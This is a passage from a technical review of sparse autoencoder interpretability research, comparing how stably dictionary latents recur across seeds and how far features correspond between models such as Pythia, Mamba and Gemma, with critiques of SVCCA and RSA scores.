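Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK dictionaries, even at the same level of sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a finer comparison on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents per dictionary. The main experiment used 96 TopK dictionaries, so each latent in one of them had 95 chances to reappear in another. A latent counts as stable if it finds a partner with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and as unstable if it does so in at most 5%. (JumpReLU, in the table below, silences each latent below a threshold that it learns for that latent.)

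| Dictionary type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 dictionaries are more stable but reconstruct the activations less well at similar sparsity. Poor reconstruction does not fully explain their stability. The L1 dictionary needs 91 active latents to explain almost the same variance as the TopK dictionary with 32, but it still has more stable latents.

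Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, take the opposite view of TopK, arguing that high consistency is possible and that TopK is a good way to achieve it. They rely partly on a theorem from the mathematics of sparse coding. Two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if both reconstruct suitable data exactly with at most $k$ active latents each time and no two such combinations of latents give the same vector. On artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, TopK dictionaries recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard dictionaries.

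The theorem's conditions are far from those of a real language model. The artificial dictionaries had exactly as many latents as there were features, and the correct number of active latents. Nobody knows either number for GPT-2, and the TopK dictionaries in the table leave about 10% of the variance or more unexplained. On real activations, Song and colleagues report an average matched cosine of about 0.80 for TopK. Even with an average that high, many latents may not count as shared. If half the latents had a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

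Agreement depends on the number of active latents within TopK as well. For dictionaries of 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents recurred in both of the other seeds with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and 3.4% with $k = 256$. Most latents in the $k = 256$ dictionary hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% recurred.

The ceiling also varies with the layer and the size of the dictionary, so a ceiling measured at one layer may not apply to another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that increasing the size of TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% on layer 7 but lowered it from 14% to 5% on layer 4.

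### Latents that do not recur and the space they span

A latent may fail to reappear because the second dictionary lacks its direction, or because that dictionary describes the same region of activation space with different latents. The geometry of the 96 GPT-2 dictionaries supports the second explanation for many unstable latents. The researchers took the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents and measured how much of another dictionary's unstable latents lay along them. These directions closely approximated the other dictionary's unstable latents, although the individual latents rarely matched.

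An artificial example shows how this can happen. The researchers generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, of which 80 had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, so a dictionary can divide up the plane in many equally good ways. The trained dictionaries recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the 20 features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, although the plane itself recurred.

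In GPT-2 the effect is less clear. Its unstable latents have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 (59–65%), compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random subspace of 450 dimensions contains 59% of the squared length of a typical vector, so some overlap between seeds is inevitable. The evidence also does not show that every unstable latent arises this way.

Unstable latents matter less to the model than stable ones. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To allow for this difference, the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but deleting the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatically generated descriptions include the word "substring" for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones, which more often respond to phrases and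 grammatical roles. Counting every latent equally therefore understates how much of a dictionary's useful content recurs.

Lim and colleagues found that they could use a single dictionary to partly predict which of its latents will recur. The best single predictor was how close a latent's decoder direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to be more reliable. Given one stable and one unstable latent, this measure ranks the stable one higher about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. A predictor that combined six such measures and was fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-410M as one fitted on Pythia-410M itself. It could help researchers set aside unreliable latents before they compare two models.

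### More data and different training

If retrained dictionaries disagree because they are undertrained, more data should increase their agreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. Under Paulo and Belrose's rule, the share of matching latents rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that sets the number of active latents per batch. For L1 dictionaries, it rose from 28% to 41% to 47%. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference's much earlier, so a dictionary that reconstructs well may still have latents that would change substantially with more training.

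This experiment varies the amount of data, though, not the seed. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries, for example latent 1,507 with latent 1,507. That would be unlikely unless the two runs started from the same weights. If they did, independently seeded dictionaries would presumably agree less at the same amounts of data.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* varies the amount of data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, using independent seeds. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising at a slowing rate. On this evidence, more data reduces seed dependence but does not remove it.

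Some of the instability comes from the training method. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) forced the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to equal 1, which removes some of the freedom that lets dictionaries trained from different seeds differ. Their dictionaries agreed better across seeds and reconstructed the activations better.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights instead. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, this raised the share of matching latents from under 2% to about 35% of those still alive. But the penalty also left about 90% of the latents dead, so the number of matches grew much less than the share. At $k = 40$, it rose from at most about 330 (2% of the original 16,384 latents) to about 600 (35% of the 1,699 still alive).

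Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK dictionaries on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, as did Lim and colleagues. Judged by decoder direction alone, fewer than 10% of latents passed the 0.7 threshold in Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalised dictionaries, compared with 64% in Lim and colleagues' dictionaries with $k = 64$. The dictionaries differed in size and in other training details, and it isn't clear which of these accounts for the gap. A cross-model study therefore has to measure its own ceiling, even when the literature reports one for the same model and layer.

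### Pythia against Mamba

Wang and colleagues measured their own floor and two ceilings for agreement in their comparison of Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. A transformer such as Pythia can access every earlier token through its attention layers, whereas Mamba compresses earlier tokens into a running state of fixed size. Both models were trained on the same text, the Pile, so architecture is the main difference between them.

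The researchers compared each latent in Pythia's 12 dictionaries with every latent in Mamba's 24 and recorded the highest correlation between their activations over 1 million tokens. All the dictionaries were of the L1 type, with 24,576 latents each. To set a floor, the researchers repeated the comparison with random dictionaries of the same size and sparsity in place of Mamba's. They set the lower of two ceilings by comparing Pythia with a second Pythia that had a different seed and data order, and the higher by comparing the original Pythia's dictionaries with retrained ones for the same model.

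| Compared with Pythia-160M's latents | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random dictionaries | below 0.196 with 99% probability |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Pythia-160M with a new seed | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia with retrained dictionaries | 0.806 |

The Mamba score is far above the floor and only slightly below the score for a reseeded Pythia. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Pythia's MLP neurons matched much less well, with best correlations to the nearest equivalent in Mamba averaging 0.291, against a random baseline of 0.078. That comparison is rough because Mamba has no exact counterpart to MLP neurons.

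Matched latents also tend to sit at the same relative depth. The best match for a latent in layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 is most likely to be around layer $2l$ of Mamba's 24. For instance, a latent for the phrase "more or less" in layer 6 of Pythia matched one for the same phrase in layer 12 of Mamba. The correspondence breaks down in Pythia's final layer, possibly because the dictionary there is poor. It is also somewhat inexact at the start, where Mamba's first seven layers mostly match Pythia's first three. The matching rule does not favour similar depths, so this pattern is further evidence that the matches are not accidental.

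### Why 0.806 and 30% are compatible

Wang and colleagues' 0.806 and Paulo and Belrose's 30% both describe retrained dictionaries for an unchanged model, but they measure different things, so they can differ without conflicting. Wang and colleagues report an average, to which mediocre matches still contribute. Paulo and Belrose report the share of latents that match, and a latent with a cosine of 0.69 does not count. They also require two one-to-one matchings within a single layer to agree, while Wang and colleagues accept the best partner from any layer.

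A threshold can greatly change the measured agreement, as it did for Ghosh and colleagues' smallest BatchTopK dictionary. The encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of latents, and the average decoder cosine was 0.45, but only 2% of latents passed the full test.

The dictionaries also differ. Wang and colleagues used the L1 type, which is more stable, and their dictionaries had less than a fifth as many latents as the one for Llama. When they repeated the comparison with TopK dictionaries, the score for retrained dictionaries fell from 0.806 to 0.726.

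A rough calculation connects the two measures. Lim and colleagues checked the firing patterns of latents whose decoder directions had recurred across seeds, and found a median activation correlation of 0.90. Suppose that 42% of latents, Paulo and Belrose's figure for Pythia-160M, correlate with their partners at 0.90 and the rest at 0.60. The average is then

$$0.42 \times 0.90 + 0.58 \times 0.60 \approx 0.73,$$

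which is about what Wang and colleagues measured for TopK. The value of 0.60 is an assumption, but not a far-fetched one, since a latent that splits into two equal halves still correlates with each of them at about 0.71.

A cross-model result therefore has to be compared with a ceiling measured by the same matching rule. Two models that shared 30% of their latents under Paulo and Belrose's rule would agree as much as two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, but an average correlation of 0.30 under Wang and colleagues' rule would be not far above chance.

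### How much of the shortfall architecture explains

The score for Pythia and Mamba falls short of 1 by 0.319. Retraining the dictionaries on the same model already costs 0.194. Reseeding the model costs another $0.806 - 0.725 = 0.081$, and changing the architecture a further $0.725 - 0.681 = 0.044$. If these effects simply add up, architecture explains about 14% of the shortfall, the retraining of the model about 25%, and the dictionaries about 61%. The same calculation for two of Wang and colleagues' other experiments gives a similar ranking for one and a different one for the other:

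| Experiment | Mamba | Reseeded or alternative Pythia | Retrained dictionaries | Share of shortfall due to architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, L1 dictionaries | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 14% |
| Small models, TopK dictionaries | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 10% |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 26% |

All the scores are higher at 2.8 billion parameters, but the gap attributed to architecture is slightly larger, at 0.055. The second transformer in that experiment was Pythia-2.8B-v0, an alternative version of the first. If the two versions are more alike than two independently seeded models would be, the score between them is too high and the gap attributed to architecture is overstated. In the small models, the gap between Mamba and the reseeded Pythia stayed between about 0.02 and 0.05 when the researchers changed the sparsity penalty, the dictionary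 size or the text.

The 14% is only an estimate, and one bias makes it too low. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia latent had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba but about 295,000 in the second Pythia, and a larger pool makes a high score more likely.

The direction of the comparison matters even more. When Wang and colleagues started from Mamba's latents and looked for partners in Pythia, the average rose to 0.74, higher than the 0.71–0.72 between the two Pythias, even though the architectures differ. They attribute this to more of Mamba's layers holding simple features, which correlate better with their partners. The proper ceiling for this direction would come from comparing Mamba with a second Mamba, but all their retrained baselines are Pythia models.

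The bias towards simple features also affects a comparison in the original direction. The Pythia latents that GPT-4o rated as simpler correlated more strongly with their best matches in both Mamba and the reseeded Pythia. To cancel this effect, Wang and colleagues took each Pythia latent's best correlation in Mamba and subtracted its best correlation in the reseeded Pythia. The two correlations differed by less than 0.05 for more than 60% of latents, and the difference lay between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90%.

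Changing the architecture thus reduces agreement mostly for a minority of latents. If the 60% contribute roughly nothing to the average drop of 0.044, the other 40% drop by about 0.11 on average. Some of these might be features that Mamba lacks, but the researchers could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. Latents with a low correlation can also share an abstract theme. In one pair, with a correlation of 0.355, the Pythia latent responds to certain kinds of intellectual works and the Mamba latent to long words related to books, videos and events.

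Mamba may also be a favourable case. Wang and colleagues tested RWKV-169M, which combines elements of transformers and of recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The average correlation between Pythia's latents and their matches in RWKV was 0.61. That is 0.115 below the average for the reseeded Pythia, a gap more than twice as large as Mamba's. Matching RWKV's latents to Pythia's gave an average of only 0.49. An estimate of how much a change of architecture reduces agreement therefore depends heavily on which architectures one compares.

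*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, 2026) compares Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which two latents both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Nagaraj reports that 99.98% of Mamba's latents cluster near the upper end of the observed range and finds no systematic divergence between the models. This is hard to reconcile with the seed experiments, in which many latents have no close match even when dictionaries are retrained on the same model. The high agreement may be due more to a lenient measure than to similarity between the two models.

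Besides individual features, Wang and colleagues studied a mechanism called induction. When a text contains the sequence A B and later A again, language models tend to predict B. In a transformer, one attention head links each token to the one before it, and a second head uses that link to retrieve B. To find the equivalent in Mamba, the researchers replaced selected internal activations with ones from an altered text and observed how the prediction changed. Mamba also stores what followed A and retrieves it when A returns, mainly using the running state in layer 17. However, it writes the information about A and B into that state one token late, at the position after B. A short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, makes the delay possible, but the researchers do not know why Mamba learns to use it.

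## Comparing the geometry of matched features

Two latents with a high activation correlation fire on much the same text, but their models may still arrange features differently. For example, the latents for "king" and "queen" may have similar decoder directions in one model while their partners in another model do not. Lan and colleagues tested for such differences in several pairs of models. They matched latents by activation correlation, then compared the decoder directions of the matched latents as a group.

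### From matched latents to two matrices

The comparison uses one layer from each model at a time. Lan and colleagues ran about 30,000 tokens of web text through Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m and correlated every latent in one model's dictionary with every latent in the other's. They then matched each latent in the smaller model with the most correlated latent in the larger one.

The researchers remove most of these matches before the final comparison. They exclude latents whose top five tokens include a full stop, comma, exclamation mark, question mark, hyphen, space, line break or padding token. They also drop a match if the two latents share none of their top five tokens, or if their correlation is below 0.1. For the main results, they also remove many-to-one matches, in which several latents share a partner.

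For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 8,170 of 32,768 latents remain after punctuation and the like are removed, and 4,796 (15%) remain after many-to-one matches are also removed. For layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, the figures are 4,214 and 3,553 (22%) out of 16,384. Across layer pairs, about 20% of matches typically remain, ranging from roughly 10% to 30%.

The decoder directions of the surviving latents then form the rows of two matrices, $X$ for one model and $Y$ for the other. Row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ are the directions of the $i$-th matched pair. For the Pythia models, $X$ has 512 columns and $Y$ has 768. The two scores that follow allow different widths because they only require the rows to correspond.

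Researchers normally apply these scores to activations, with each row representing an input that both networks received. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) used the first score this way to compare image-recognition networks. In Lan and colleagues' version, each row represents a latent, so the scores measure how the dictionaries' directions are arranged relative to one another.

### What SVCCA and RSA measure

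SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) has two stages. The first finds the main directions of each matrix, those along which its rows vary most, and discards the rest as probable noise. Raghu and colleagues generally keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variance. Call the reduced matrices $X'$ and $Y'$. The second stage looks for a weighted combination of columns in each matrix such that the two resulting lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible:

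$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(X'a,\ Y'b).$$

It then finds a second pair of combinations, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller matrix has no directions left. The score is the average of the $m$ correlations found:

$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i.$$

RSA (representational similarity analysis) works with distances between latents. It computes the distance between every two rows of $X$ and between the corresponding two rows of $Y$, ranks each list of distances from shortest to longest, and correlates the ranks:

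$$\text{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,\ \mathrm{rank}\,\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\big), \quad i<j.$$

Neither score changes if one rotates or enlarges a whole space, but SVCCA ignores much more than that. Suppose that two models each have four latents, with decoder directions in a plane:

| Latent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| woman | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
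| king | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| queen | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

Model B's rectangle is model A's stretched to three times its width and shrunk to a third of its height. SVCCA fits such distortions perfectly, so its score is 1. Yet "man" is closer to "woman" than to "king" in model A, and the reverse is true in model B. RSA gives a score of 0.5 because the short and long sides of the rectangle have swapped ranks in length and only the diagonals have kept theirs.

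Mismatching two of the latents, so that "king" in A is paired with "queen" in B and vice versa, lowers RSA to −0.5. SVCCA falls only to 0.5, because the direction that separates royalty from commoners still lines up perfectly. SVCCA averages 0.67 over all 24 ways of pairing the four latents. With three latents, it would be 1 for every pairing, since any triangle can be stretched into any other.

If SVCCA keeps $p$ directions from one model and $q$ from the other, and there are $n$ matched pairs, then at least $p + q - (n-1)$ of the correlations equal 1 however the features are paired, provided that this number is positive. Even when there are enough pairs that no correlation has to equal 1, the chance level remains above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, fed unrelated random data to SVCCA, RSA and several other scores and found systematically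 inflated values. For most such scores, these values grow with the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples.

A raw score therefore needs a comparison with chance. Lan and colleagues pair the same latents at random, usually 100 times for whole dictionaries, and recompute the score each time. The p-value is the share of random pairings that score at least as high as the real pairing.

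### Results for whole dictionaries

Almost every pair of layers, one from Pythia-70m and one from Pythia-160m, scored higher on both SVCCA and RSA than all or nearly all of its random pairings. The exception was layer 0, the first in each model, whose scores never differed reliably from chance. Lan and colleagues suggest that it may contain few meaningful features. Scores were highest in the middle of the models, between layers 1–3 of Pythia-70m and layers 4–7 of Pythia-160m. The last layer of Pythia-70m was most similar to the later layers of Pythia-160m.

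Comparing Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. Middle layers scored highest, the last layer of Gemma-1-2B (layer 17) scored best against later layers of Gemma-2-2B, and early layers, such as layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B, scored very low.

The clearest result across sizes comes from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Layer 11 of the smaller model and layer 21 of the larger had an SVCCA of 0.70 (0.009 for random pairings) and an RSA of 0.195 (0.0004 for random pairings). Because the larger models took longer to run, the random averages come from only ten pairings at a single pair of layers. The two layers are 42% and 50% of the way through their models, so similar features sit at similar relative depths, as they did in Pythia and Mamba.

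The researchers compared only layer 25 of Llama 3-8B-Instruct with layer 25 of Llama 3.1-8B, using 10,000 tokens. About 7% of the matches remained after filtering. These had an average activation correlation of 0.66 and an SVCCA of 0.3, roughly the same as in the later layers of the Pythia and Gemma models.

Each of these comparisons stays within a single model family. Lan and colleagues never paired Pythia with Gemma, or Gemma with Llama, because their matching requires a common tokenizer. They tried pairing latents by meaning instead, which worked for some examples but not others. The results therefore show that the same pattern occurs within several families, but not that a Pythia feature has a counterpart in Gemma. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes extending the approach to monolingual models, which have no vocabulary in common.

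### Groups of latents for one concept

Lan and colleagues also compared smaller groups of latents, each about one subject. They asked GPT-4 for lists of single-token keywords related to concepts such as emotions or countries and removed ambiguous words by hand. They put a latent in a group if at least one keyword appeared among its five strongest tokens, then matched latents within each group and calculated the same scores. The table gives results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m against layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B against layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. "Random" is the average SVCCA over 1,000 shuffled pairings.

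| Group | Pythia pairs | SVCCA | Random | RSA | Gemma pairs | SVCCA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
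| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All the Pythia groups scored significantly higher than their random pairings at the 5% level. In Gemma, the countries scored 0.39, which was not significant (p = 0.07), although the same score would have been far above chance for a group of 200. SVCCA and RSA can also rank the groups very differently. Countries had the second-highest SVCCA score in Pythia but one of the lowest RSA scores. The names of the months, for which only RSA is available, had the highest RSA score, at 0.76.

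Small groups score higher by chance for the same reason that four points in a plane do. Two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers have an average absolute correlation of about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.05 for 228 numbers, 0.12 for 46 and 0.16 for 24. These values almost exactly match the random averages in the table.

The pattern also suggests that the published SVCCA scores use very few directions, perhaps only one from each dictionary. Averaging over many directions, each fitted to correlate as strongly as possible, would give random pairings much higher scores. For example, if the Emotions comparison had kept 20 directions per model, at least $20 + 20 - 23 = 17$ of the 20 correlations would be exactly 1 even for random pairings, so the random average could not be 0.15. The same reasoning applies to the whole dictionaries. If the typical 20% of matched pairs remained for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B,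 there would be about 3,300, fewer than the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. If the comparison used all those dimensions, every pairing would score 1, and random pairings would not average 0.009.

If this inference is right, an SVCCA of 0.83 means that the emotion latents fall in a similar order along one main direction in both models. This is a much weaker correspondence than the two groups having the same shape across all dimensions. RSA, which compares all dimensions at once, is 0.46 for the same latents.

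Gröger and colleagues propose a way to put scores with different chance levels on one scale. They take the value $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffled pairings exceed, and convert a score $s$ with a maximum of 1 into

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

If random scores behave like the correlations of single lists, $\tau$ is about 0.40 for 24 pairs and 0.13 for 228. The Emotions score in Pythia then falls from 0.83 to about 0.7, and the Time score from 0.59 to about 0.5. Both remain substantial, but the Countries score in Gemma falls to zero.

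The choice of layers also matters more for small groups. Lan and colleagues present layers 3 and 5 as one example out of 55 possible pairs of Pythia layers. Among 55 unrelated comparisons of 24 latents, the highest score would be about 0.5 by chance. The Emotions score is well above that, but a score of 0.5 for a group of similar size could be due to chance if someone had picked the layers because they scored highest.

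The choice of keywords may also affect the score. "Free" and "pain" account for eight of the 25 keyword matches among the 24 emotion latents in Pythia-70m, and for nine matches in Pythia-160m. Lan and colleagues conclude from the similar counts in the two models that no single keyword is heavily over-represented. But if the latents for "free" form a cluster away from those for "pain" in both models, that alone would raise the score, and "free" is often not an emotion word.

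### A second comparison of Gemma 2 at two sizes

*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in more detail. It used greedy one-to-one matching instead of removing many-to-one matches. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. It stayed between 0.64 and 0.71 across neighbouring middle layers, fell to about 0.35 in early layers, and averaged 0.37 for layer 39 of the larger model. RSA scores followed the same pattern but were less than a third as high, with a peak of 0.22. Random pairings had an average SVCCA between 0.005 and 0.034.

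When Son and colleagues let several latents share a partner, the peak fell only slightly, to 0.69. Replacing activation correlation with cosine similarity or Euclidean distance made no significant difference. The agreement with Lan and colleagues' 0.70 shows that the result holds under a different matching rule, but it is weaker evidence of replication because both groups used ready-made dictionaries for the same two models.

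Reporting only the best pair of layers overstates how similar two models are, and Gröger and colleagues show that the bias grows with the number of layers searched. This bias can't explain the peak here, because random pairings score so low with thousands of latents that even the best of several dozen would remain far below 0.73.

Son and colleagues then merged concept groups to see whether models also share the arrangement of broader subjects. Between layer 10 of each model, Emotion and Time scored 0.62, and Nature and People scored 0.63. But Country and People scored 0.03 between layer 10 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, below the average of 0.13 for random pairings of the same latents.

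The paper suggests that countries and people are a less natural combination, which the models are unlikely to have grouped together in training. This explanation seems to have been fitted to the result. Nothing in the method establishes beforehand that people belong with nature more than with countries, and the low score also comes from different layers. The reported p-value of 0.02 is also puzzling, because a score well below the random average should be lower than the scores of most random pairings.

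A simpler explanation is that the score depends on one direction. Merging two groups can change which direction is the main one. If the main directions then differ between the two models, the score can drop almost to zero even though most of the latents keep their arrangement. If this explanation is right, 0.03 is poor evidence that the models represent countries and people differently, and a high score for another merged group is also weaker evidence that the models are similar.

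Son and colleagues also tested two-word phrases, made by joining keywords from two groups, but for only one combination of concepts, Emotion and Time. These phrases scored 0.27 between layer 6 of the smaller model and layer 2 of the larger, and 0.53 between layer 6 and layer 10, with random averages of 0.02. In the early layers, the phrases scored much higher than either concept alone. The researchers take this as a sign that early layers already represent some phrases as units, but one combination is too little to establish that.

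### What filtering does to the result

The high scores apply only to the matches that survive filtering. A pair survives only if its two latents share one of their five strongest tokens, so the remaining sample favours latents for recognisable words. Removing many-to-one matches also excludes cases in which several latents in one dictionary correspond to a single latent in the other. An SVCCA of 0.70 for a fifth of the latents does not show whether the other four fifths have any common arrangement.

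Lan and colleagues set punctuation aside because two latents can fire on the same punctuation mark but represent different things. For example, one latent might fire on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" and another on the one in "that cat ate!". By the time a middle layer processes an exclamation mark, its vector also carries information about the preceding words, so the first latent may represent names and the second food. Matching them because they both fire on exclamation marks would be a mistake. On this view, filtering out punctuation removes bad matches like this one and leaves the good ones.

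They tested the effect on two dictionaries for the same one-layer model, both trained on children's stories but with different random seeds. Removing latents that fire on full stops and padding tokens raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. As a control, they instead removed latents for seven randomly chosen tokens, and SVCCA stayed at 0.73. The control would be stronger if it removed as many latents as the punctuation filter did, since full stops and padding are very common and seven random tokens may affect only a few latents.

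The filter uses only the text on which latents fire, so it does not select directly for similar geometry. The comparison can therefore test whether latents that fire on similar text are also arranged similarly, and in the middle layers they are, to some extent. The filtered score cannot be used to estimate how much of a whole dictionary recurs.

### Few tokens and a weak comparison

Thirty thousand tokens is a small sample for a dictionary of 32,768 latents. EleutherAI's dictionary for Pythia-70m has 16 active latents per token, so an average latent fires only about 15 times in the sample, and rarer ones hardly at all. Lan and colleagues used even fewer tokens for Gemma (22,500) and Llama (10,000), while Wang and colleagues used 1 million to match Pythia with Mamba.

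Chance matches should lower the scores because they behave like random pairings, but some false matches could raise them. If "Paris" occurs once in the sample, a latent for capital cities in one model and a latent for French names in the other might each fire only on that token. They would then correlate perfectly, share a top token and pass every filter. Their decoder directions might also both lie near those of other latents for France, which would make the two spaces seem more similar even though the matched latents capture different features.

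Lan and colleagues repeated the Pythia comparison with 90,000 tokens and found similar scores at all but one layer. They also matched latents on 40,000 tokens from each of two different text collections and again got similar results. These checks make it unlikely that the overall pattern depends on a particular sample. But a latent fires on average only about 44 times in 90,000 tokens, so the checks provide weaker evidence about rare latents.

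Random pairing is also an easy baseline to beat because it destroys all correspondence between the two dictionaries. A score above it shows only that the real pairing carries some information about geometry. With 4,796 pairs, a correlation of 0.05 would be highly significant but mean almost nothing in practice, so the size of the score is more informative than its p-value.

For the concept groups, Lan and colleagues added a second test, in which they picked random sets of latents as large as the concept groups, matched the latents within those sets and computed the score again. The concept groups did better at every layer. But a random set of 24 latents from one dictionary will contain few, if any, true counterparts of 24 random latents from the other. The concept groups could therefore win simply because they contain better matches. A stricter test would compare each group with an equal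 number of well-correlated pairs drawn from the whole dictionaries. Lan and colleagues describe this test but leave it to future work, so their claim that concept groups are especially similar remains unproven. (A separate control, with dictionaries for a model with random weights, gave very low scores.)

Dictionary training also limits how high these scores can go. When Lan and colleagues trained two dictionaries for Pythia-70m that differed only in the random seed, the average SVCCA between matching layers was 0.376. These dictionaries were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with 8.2 billion for EleutherAI's, and only about 2–4% of their matches remained after filtering. The dictionaries for the small story model scored 0.94. A cross-model score of 0.35 may therefore be close to the limit for one set of dictionaries and far below it for another.

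### When the measures disagree

RSA stays low even where SVCCA is high. The best RSA score for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B is 0.22, so the ranks of the distances between features in one model predict only about 5% of the variation in the ranks in the other ($0.22^2 \approx 0.05$). If matched features had the same arrangement in both models, one would expect a much higher score.

This may be partly because RSA gives every distance equal weight. The 4,796 matched latents in the two Pythia layers have about 11.5 million distances between them, most of them between unrelated latents whose directions are almost at right angles. For directions of length 1, two latents with a cosine of 0 are 1.41 apart, and two with a cosine of 0.05 are 1.38 apart. Ranking millions of such nearly equal distances largely ranks noise, and the few distances between related latents, such as those for "king" and "queen",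 hardly affect the score.

Work on other kinds of models makes this plausible. Gröger and colleagues compared the activations of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images, across 204 pairs of models. After they corrected for chance, similarity no longer rose clearly with model size and quality on SVCCA and other global scores. It still rose on scores that measure only whether each item has the same ten nearest neighbours in both models. Larger and better models were therefore more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. If the same holds for matched latents, RSA understates what the dictionaries have in common, and a nearest-neighbour score on decoder directions would be a better test.

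Lan and colleagues report that a set of matches can have an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, the score was 0.03 when several latents could share a partner and 0.35 when they could not. Shared partners may cause these low scores. If hundreds of latents in one model have the same partner, that partner's decoder direction fills hundreds of rows in the other model's matrix and may become the main direction there, with no equivalent in the first model.

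In Son and colleagues' comparison, activation correlation and SVCCA disagree systematically. The highest activation correlations after filtering were between early layers and between late ones, including layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger, where SVCCA was low. A possible explanation is that early and late layers contain many latents for single tokens, which tend to correlate strongly regardless of their decoder directions. Middle layers therefore agree most in the geometry of matched latents, but not in their firing patterns.

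### The narrower claim

Lan and colleagues claim only weak universality, a more modest conclusion than some of their scores suggest. Their paper was first released in October 2024 as *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, but by its May 2025 revision the title had become *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They look for large subspaces in which dictionaries agree, rather than expecting entire dictionaries to agree. They accept that many parts of the dictionaries differ, and they leave open whether this is because the models differ or because sparse autoencoders capture shared features inconsistently.

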